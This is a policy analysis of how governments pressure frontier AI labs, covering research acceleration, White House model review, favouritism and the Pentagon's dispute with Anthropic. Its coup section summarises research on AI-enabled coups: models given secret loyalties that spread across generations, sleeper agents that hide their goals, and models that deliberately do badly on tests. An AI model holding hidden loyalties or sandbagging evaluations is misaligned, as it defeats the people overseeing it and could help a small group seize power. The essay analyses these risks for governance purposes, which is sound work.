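A government that wants to act before a lab gets too far ahead has to notice the acceleration in time. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

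The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

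Mowshowitz notes that the public data fit steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos arrived, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when one adds Anthropic's internal models. METR could add them because Anthropic gave it access. The company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave officials who have only the public version unable to check the conclusion.

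### How close the labs are

Most of the leading labs still seem to be within months of one another. In August, Albergotti (2026) judged Google's best models to be six months behind the state of the art in coding. The forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, entered the index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis in ninth place. FutureSearch did not expect a Gemini model to lead that index until around November 2027. Ninth place probably exaggerates how far Google trails other companies, though, since one lab can hold several of the higher places.

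If research at the leading lab runs at double speed, Google's six-month lag equals a year of progress at the old pace. That is a serious commercial handicap, but it does not leave Google powerless. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and owning data centres gives it power that model rankings do not measure. The rankings also leave out unreleased models, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller than they look.

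For now, then, a government can still switch suppliers, as Patel pointed out. Cotra's argument concerns a future in which it can't.

### From a lead to a coup

A company with a large technical lead would still have to turn that lead into political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a few people, such as heads of state, generals or AI executives, might use AI to seize power. The paper is about systems much more capable than today's, which would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. It gives three reasons why such systems would make coups easier.

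One risk is that a leader could replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse an order to fire on a crowd or ignore an election. Robots might carry out such orders. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robots and trains them to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority if they conflict.

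Governments could do a lot about this from outside the labs because they choose what their armies buy. They could, for example, require several officers to approve an order. But the danger comes from presidents at least as much as from chief executives, since a president already commands the army and has a legitimate reason to want its machines to obey. A lab's staff could also lose their power to object if the company replaced them with obedient AI, and officials would struggle to detect this without access to the company.

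Another danger is AI with hidden loyalties. A chief executive could tell the lab's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until the army bought one of the models. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought thought that AI deception in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. It expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over the research.

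To find a hidden loyalty in an AI model, someone has to examine the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally also the training code and the record of changes to it. A government can't find one by threatening a lab's contract. It could use its power to get inspectors into the lab, but they might still miss the loyalty if the lab's AI were much better than theirs. Officials could plant hidden loyalties too, although Forethought thinks lab leaders are the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their staff with AI that obeys only them.

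The last danger, exclusive access, relates to the lead Cotra describes. Labs use their models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive could demand an unrestricted version that even most employees cannot use. With such a model, a small group might hack an army's autonomous weapons or secretly design and build its own. It might not need many weapons, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

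Governments can address part of this problem by requiring labs to report what their internal models can do and to share access to them. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, companies had no duty to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. Checking these disclosures requires inspection, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. Heads of state could abuse exclusive access as easily as labs could. They could demand the best models on security grounds, or merge the labs into one national project that stayed years ahead of everyone else.

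Government pressure could therefore move power from a chief executive to a president without making a coup less likely. Forethought wants contracts to limit how officials may use AI because a government cannot change those terms alone. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" language would weaken those limits. Officials may have good military reasons for the demand, but a company that accepts it gives up one check on those officials.

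Forethought's illustrative scenarios show that a coup by a lab is conceivable, but they don't show that it is likely. Several of them require fully autonomous armies or factories that run without people. A lab would still need metal, electricity and somewhere to assemble its robots, and an attentive government might notice.

### Opening up the labs

Cotra proposes two legal requirements. Labs would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that. A third party would check that labs complied with both.

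Compulsory access would stop a lab from quietly keeping a much better model to itself. It would also make labs sell dangerous abilities to anyone who could pay, which Anthropic was trying to avoid when it held back Mythos. Forethought suggests a compromise in which the public would get general-purpose abilities where that is safe, and riskier ones would go to a wider circle of lab staff, auditors and people in the executive and the legislature. Access to the same model would still not make everyone equal. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that labs run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

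A government that blocks a release can make this problem worse. If the lab keeps using the model internally, its advantage over everyone else lasts longer.

Training models to follow the law would help restrain presidents as well as chief executives. But people disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, when a coup is most likely. Some preparations for a coup may also be legal. Forethought suggests that inserting secret loyalties into models, for example, might need its own ban. It also recommends that armies use AI from several independent labs, so that a hidden loyalty in one lab's models would not spread through the whole force.

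That advice only works if several labs remain good enough to supply an army. Cotra considered trying to keep them level, but thought this would be hard to engineer and would tighten the race between them, leaving less time for the work of keeping AI under human control. A lab that is six months ahead can spend a month on extra safety tests without losing its lead, but a lab that is two weeks ahead cannot. Delays also set a lab back further when research is faster. If research were ten times faster, a lab that paused for two weeks would miss about five months of progress at the old pace.

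A government could ease that conflict by requiring every lab to do the same tests and accept the same delay, so that none would fall behind the others by being careful. The rule would not cover foreign labs unless their own governments joined in. Pressure on only one lab slows that lab and lets its rivals catch up or pull ahead, whether or not they are more careful.

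## The case that pressure at officials' discretion breeds favouritism

If pressure on one lab helps its rivals, every lab has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who decide which labs to pressure. Critics of discretionary pressure accept that the state can coerce AI companies, but object that labs have a strong reason to win over an official who can grant or withhold something very valuable without following published rules. Pressure meant to control the labs may then draw them further into government.

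### How approval turns into favour

According to this argument, approval is valuable because a new frontier model leads its rivals for a few months at most, so a delay of several weeks uses up much of its highest-earning period. Customers want early access too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that a place among the "trusted partners" who can use new models before the public might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

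Nobody outside the process knows how to earn that approval. In early August, the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models and planned to show it only to the companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it. A lab that cannot read the standard can guess which safety improvements will matter and make those, or it can get to know the officials who will decide.

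The labs have been building relationships with government officials. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the end of June it had spent more than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists had met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, and Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the White House ballroom, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

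The lobbying figures are weak evidence that discretion breeds favouritism, because these companies were growing fast and would have lobbied over binding rules too. Anthropic outspent OpenAI and still received harsher treatment. This may be because lobbying money buys little influence, or because a company in trouble with the government spends more on lobbying.

When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it approached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted a source who called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, and described companies as dealing with personalities and politics as much as policy. A published procedure could have named an office to receive and test such warnings, but instead a good deal depended on which cabinet member would listen.

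Rivals can gain when one company is out of favour with the government. Wiblin notes that OpenAI got its Pentagon contract on the same termination conditions that the government had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. But OpenAI and Microsoft then supported Anthropic's case in court, perhaps because they feared the same treatment more than they valued the business a competitor had lost.

That fear gives the executive power over all the labs, including those it has never threatened. In late June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. A White House official denied that the company had needed approval, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). That is formally correct, but OpenAI had announced that only customers approved by the administration could use the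 model (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). A company that felt free to refuse would be unlikely to let the government choose its customers.

### Critics on the left and the right

People who agree on little else make versions of this argument. When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, said it would create involuntary licensing under another name. By June 26 he thought events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab must do to get a licence.

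Ball's point applies even to honest officials, who may still lean towards whichever company explains itself best if they have no standard of their own. According to SmarterX's summary, he proposes that government-certified auditors check each lab against its own published safety framework. This would give officials a fixed standard, though a lab that writes its own framework has some control over how strict that standard is.

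In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the law professor J. Benton Heath asks why the leading labs might welcome officials' discretion. Heath borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman the idea of a chokepoint, a place in a network, such as a payment system or a supply chain, that others cannot avoid. Whoever controls it can reward allies, punish enemies and set the rules. Heath argues that the June order could create a chokepoint around new AI models, where the White House and a few developers would decide together who gets through.

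Heath wrote four days before the export controls, when no obvious threat backed the order, and so looked for what companies would gain by joining. They would gain the state's endorsement and a say over their competitors' access. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. A company confident of its influence might therefore benefit more from an official's discretion than from a law that bound everyone. The law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

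Later events support part of this. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its talks. Heath also worried that new models might stay limited to trusted partners indefinitely, but GPT-5.6 reached the public in about two weeks.

The theory is also hard to test. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, which seems to count against the idea that insiders prefer discretion. Heath replies that making this process mandatory would only entrench the same companies further. If OpenAI's support for either voluntary or mandatory review suggests capture, it is difficult to say what the company could support that would not.

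Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about what officials might demand in return for approval. He argued in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written in May before Trump signed the order, that a government whose approval a lab needs to earn revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. It might first ask for proof that a model will not help build cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

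Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended its controls to generative AI the next year. Regulators later withheld approval until satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values". This shows how a safety check can become control over speech, but American companies have constitutional protections and courts that Chinese companies lack. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the review in the June order was also nominally voluntary.

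The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares the worry about speech, partly because Trump had already issued an order against "woke AI". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out. The think tank concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

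In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture". The signatories accepted that national security or confidentiality could justify withholding some parts, but wanted the standards and the process made public.

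### Bargains with Intel, Nvidia and AMD

The administration had already shown with chip makers how bargaining can replace rules. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over business ties to China. Tan visited the White House a few days later, and before the end of the month Intel had agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in exchange for $8.9 billion that earlier programmes had awarded it but not yet paid.

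There is a reasonable case for the deal, since taxpayers were going to fund Intel anyway and the stake lets them share in any profit. But the terms changed between the award and the payment, after a public attack on Intel's chief executive. The government also acquired a financial interest in a company whose competitors it regulates, and it may find it hard to convince them that it treats them fairly, even if it does.

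The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. Export controls are supposed to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, but the payment served no security purpose, because it did not change how dangerous the chips were. The government published no schedule of what other exporters would have to pay.

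None of the three companies is a frontier lab, but similar bargaining may be spreading to the labs. In July 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). If the government owned part of one lab, its decisions about the others would affect the value of its own stake.

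### Are the critics inconsistent?

Many people who object to this pressure spent years asking governments to regulate AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked them on Twitter, saying that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it.

Wiblin, who was one of those people, replied that the charge reduces a complicated question to a choice between more control and less. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through. Wiblin also thinks it is reasonable to judge both a process and its results. A person might believe that cities should decide what gets built and still oppose a mayor who blocks all new housing.

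This answers Andreessen on the Pentagon dispute, because safety testing has little in common with a demand to drop limits on surveillance. The export controls, which came after Wiblin's reply, are a harder case. The government used them to force two newly launched models off the market because it feared they were dangerous, which is roughly the power many advocates of regulation had wanted it to have. These advocates can still object that officials acted without published standards, but they then have to explain how much discretion their preferred regulator would have in an emergency.

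Some of their opponents have also changed position. Technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but by late June some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

A commenter on Wiblin's essay reported seeing people who worry about AI risk become increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic, simply because it was standing up to an obviously bad actor. If that is common, unfair pressure on a lab could weaken the outside scrutiny that might help prevent capture.

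### The defence of discretion

Supporters of discretion can point out that AI moves faster than legislation. Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after he testified in 2023, and it never did. Officials learned in April 2026 how good Mythos was at hacking and had a review framework by August. An agency that had to propose a rule, collect comments and answer them would probably still have been drafting the rule by then. If Ball is right that nobody knew what standard a model like Mythos should meet, officials could not have published one in time, and a bad rule written in haste might have been worse.

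The Center for American Progress, a severe critic, accepts some of this. It wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, along with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Officials would keep some discretion in an emergency but would have to explain afterwards how they had used it.

Officials answer to voters and lab executives do not, which is another defence of official discretion. But elections are an imprecise check, because voters choose a president on many issues at once and cannot judge a framework they have not seen. Courts can also correct abuses, and a California judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. But courts can act only when someone is willing to sue, and if a company quietly agrees to a "voluntary" request, there is no order for a judge to review.

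Some of the companies under pressure have spoken well of it. Altman described the GPT-5.6 talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and the review of a later model, Astra, as a "productive process". He may well have meant it, since labs can learn from government testers, but he also had reason to be polite because he would need the same officials' goodwill for his next model. OpenAI was less positive in June, when it said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Smillie reported that Altman told CNBC government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". Because the framework is secret, others cannot easily check whether the process is understandable or fair.

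### What would distinguish favouritism from judgement

Unequal treatment does not prove favouritism, because models and companies differ. The clearest sign would be officials treating two models differently when the models had similar abilities and safeguards but their makers had different relations with the White House. Last June's cases come close. A Commerce Department order forced Anthropic's models off the market, whereas OpenAI received a request to delay. But Anthropic's models were already public and Amazon had warned of a flaw, while OpenAI had shown officials its plans before launch. Without the test results for both companies' models, outsiders cannot tell whether those differences explain the unequal treatment.

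The OpenAI case is a poor example of the simplest kind of favouritism, in which donors get what they want, because the company faced a delay despite the Brockmans' $25 million donation. The Pentagon contracts are more suspicious because, in Wiblin's comparison, two suppliers offered the same termination conditions. Even there, the Pentagon could say that it trusted one supplier more, but it would then have to show that this trust was based on something other than politics.

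Dates would help show whether officials acted out of concern for security or favouritism. If they recorded a security problem before a company criticised the administration or hired a well-connected lobbyist, the problem was probably the real reason for acting. If the reasons appeared afterwards, or changed when a company made a concession on something else, favouritism would look more likely. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks but did not describe them. It would matter a great deal whether those changes fixed weaknesses that testers had found or merely gave officials' preferred customers earlier access.

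Officials have made too few decisions so far for anyone to find a pattern in who wins and who loses. In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it, Gold reported. Publishing the framework would let outsiders compare decisions with it. To check whether officials had followed it, someone independent would also need the test results and the lists of approved customers. A congressional committee could examine these in private if they were too sensitive to release.

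## Whether a government can make a lab change its terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the department could use Claude. Officials rarely have to explain why they put pressure on a company, but in this case they did, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its emails and memos in court. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers and won in one of two courts, but there was no sign that Anthropic had given up either limit.

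### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, according to the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then it was using Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than the commercial one. Officials could use Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence or conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

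In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and on weapons that operate without human supervision. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight unsupervised. Better models might ease the worry about weapons but would make the worry about surveillance worse. From December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

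Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting in court, and the government did not dispute the account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that he "had many other vendors to choose from". He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

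These threats are hard to reconcile, because a government has little reason to force a supplier it considers dangerous to keep supplying it. They make more sense as bargaining tactics. The designation would drive away Anthropic's customers, and the Defense Production Act would take away its ability to refuse.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

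### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably conceded the point that Anthropic had refused to concede. OpenAI's protection against misuse seems to have rested more on what Amodei called a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies", though he had just lost the business to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge.

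A contract can forbid uses that the software does not block, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and might never have learned of a breach. A technical safeguard can stop a request without anyone having to discover it. But if the contract allows every lawful use, the supplier has little ground to object when officials ask it to remove the safeguard.

### Two laws and two courts

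Challenges under the two laws Hegseth had used go to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore filed two cases on March 9, one with Judge Lin in California and one with the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Small differences in wording between the two similar-looking laws mattered a great deal.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
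|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, but ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
| What officials must do first | Find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, then explain this to Congress | Make the same written finding, and let the supplier respond beforehand unless the need is urgent |
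| Which court decides | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on August 27 | The court upheld the designation on September 25, by two votes to one |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Lin first intervened on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for cases in which the claimant will probably win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the dispute as part of "an important public debate". It suspended Trump's instruction to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

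At that stage the government was warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in another declaration, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. By August the government accepted that Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered, and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

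Free speech was central to the August judgment. A company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving it would have imposed the same punishment without the speech. Judge Lin pointed to the public posts about Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and to a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

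Government lawyers replied that a quiet refusal would have worried the Pentagon just as much. Judge Lin did not believe them, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years and nobody had called them a security risk. The lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She inferred from this that accepting the clause would not have protected the company. That inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, since the refusal itself may have made officials suspicious.

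She also found that the Pentagon denied Anthropic a fair hearing. The memo relied on a mistaken belief that the company could control Claude remotely, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

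Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, thinks Judge Lin asked too little of a supplier that soldiers depend on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the Pentagon faces real uncertainty if that company keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which the ruling allowed, but a poor reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or a contractor from using it on work unrelated to the armed forces.

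### The appeals court's ruling

The three judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, they refused to pause the designation under the 2018 act, describing Anthropic's possible losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. During arguments in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

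Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. Katsas relied on Anthropic's training Claude to refuse some tasks, and on such restrictions having stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

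The evidence looks thinner in Judge Lin's account. She described one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's role. Press reports linked the dispute to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

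Under the 2018 act, "any person" can pose a risk by manipulating a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but this made little difference because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon could not keep using old models "trapped in amber". The judges also let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder remedy, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion.

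This reasoning could cover many companies, including every leading lab. All of the labs train their models to refuse some requests, so officials could say of any of them that its product might not do what a soldier asks. They could make that claim about OpenAI's technical safeguards as easily as about Anthropic's contract. Officials must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but that is a weak check if a court excuses a cursory search for alternatives because a thorough one would be inconvenient.

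Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". The word comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk designation.

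Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. But the two courts do conflict on free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Judge Lin held that officials wanted to punish its criticism. This may be partly because she was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which are much harder to explain as a contract dispute.

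### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that Congress required. The majority had thought any error harmless because Anthropic got a chance to respond afterwards and failed to change his mind.

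Some legal writers think the company's request for a rehearing has a fair chance. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when congressional records show what threats legislators had in mind. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, especially since courts seldom grant such requests. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and no decision on the request had appeared by November 20.

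### What the government wanted and what it got

| Aim | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" | It dropped most restrictions during negotiations, before the threats, but kept the two in dispute |
| Buy frontier AI without those limits | The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI |
| Remove Claude from Pentagon systems | Most classified work had moved by September |
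| Stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked the order, and some agencies began using the company's newer Mythos model |
| Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this |

The Pentagon took a little longer than planned to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove them. About a week after that deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The next day, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon be moved too and that officials were already deploying frontier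 models tuned for military use.

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if the government's measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times its annual value. Anthropic made this forecast while asking for protection, but the government offered no evidence against it.

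More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth's sweeping ban on contractors probably caused much of the alarm, but the Justice Department then narrowed the ban in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the department said that section 3252 did not stop contractors from using Claude, even to write software for a national security system.

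The worst of the forecast does not seem to have come true. Government lawyers cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and noted that its valuation had risen. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. But the injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 act, and that designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could apparently manage while it was losing the Pentagon's business, but it is much less clear whether it could have managed without the contractors and the rest of the government.

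This result gives mixed support to the view that the state keeps the upper hand. Officials could decide what the Pentagon bought, but when they tried to go beyond that, a judge or the limits of their own authority constrained them. Thompson argued that a lab must submit or face destruction. Neither has happened so far, though he had said that current models do not yet rival the armed forces.

The dispute is some evidence that labs will become harder to control. A $200 million contract gave the Pentagon little leverage over a company with billions at stake elsewhere, and officials needed half a year to stop using its product. But Anthropic never tried to keep them from leaving, and a federal judge's suspension of the wider ban helped it survive.

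The court papers give the most support to critics of discretionary pressure, but they don't fully support the critics' case. The "any lawful use" clause was a general rule that Hegseth had announced in advance. If OpenAI accepted it in full, the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to prefer OpenAI. But there was no comparable rule for what would happen to a company that refused. The same official negotiated with Anthropic, judged how dangerous it was and then kept negotiating. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that they should avoid annoying him.

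The trade association CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, drew a similar lesson from the September ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA's members sell to the government and want fewer ways to lose that business. But employees of OpenAI and Google were also worried, and filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

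### Did other suppliers give the Pentagon its leverage?

Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" suggests the Pentagon was confident because it could do without Anthropic. That explains why it could walk away, but whether it could make Anthropic change its terms depended on how much Anthropic needed the Pentagon.

Hegseth also acted as if the alternatives to Claude were not quite good enough. He raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, gave his own department six months to switch, and left Michael to continue negotiating after the designation. None of this would have been necessary if another company's model could have replaced Claude immediately.

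As a rough comparison, the administration was toughest on Anthropic where rivals could do the work, and friendlier over Mythos, whose hacking skills had no obvious substitute when Anthropic announced the model on April 7. Ten days later, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to deploy it.

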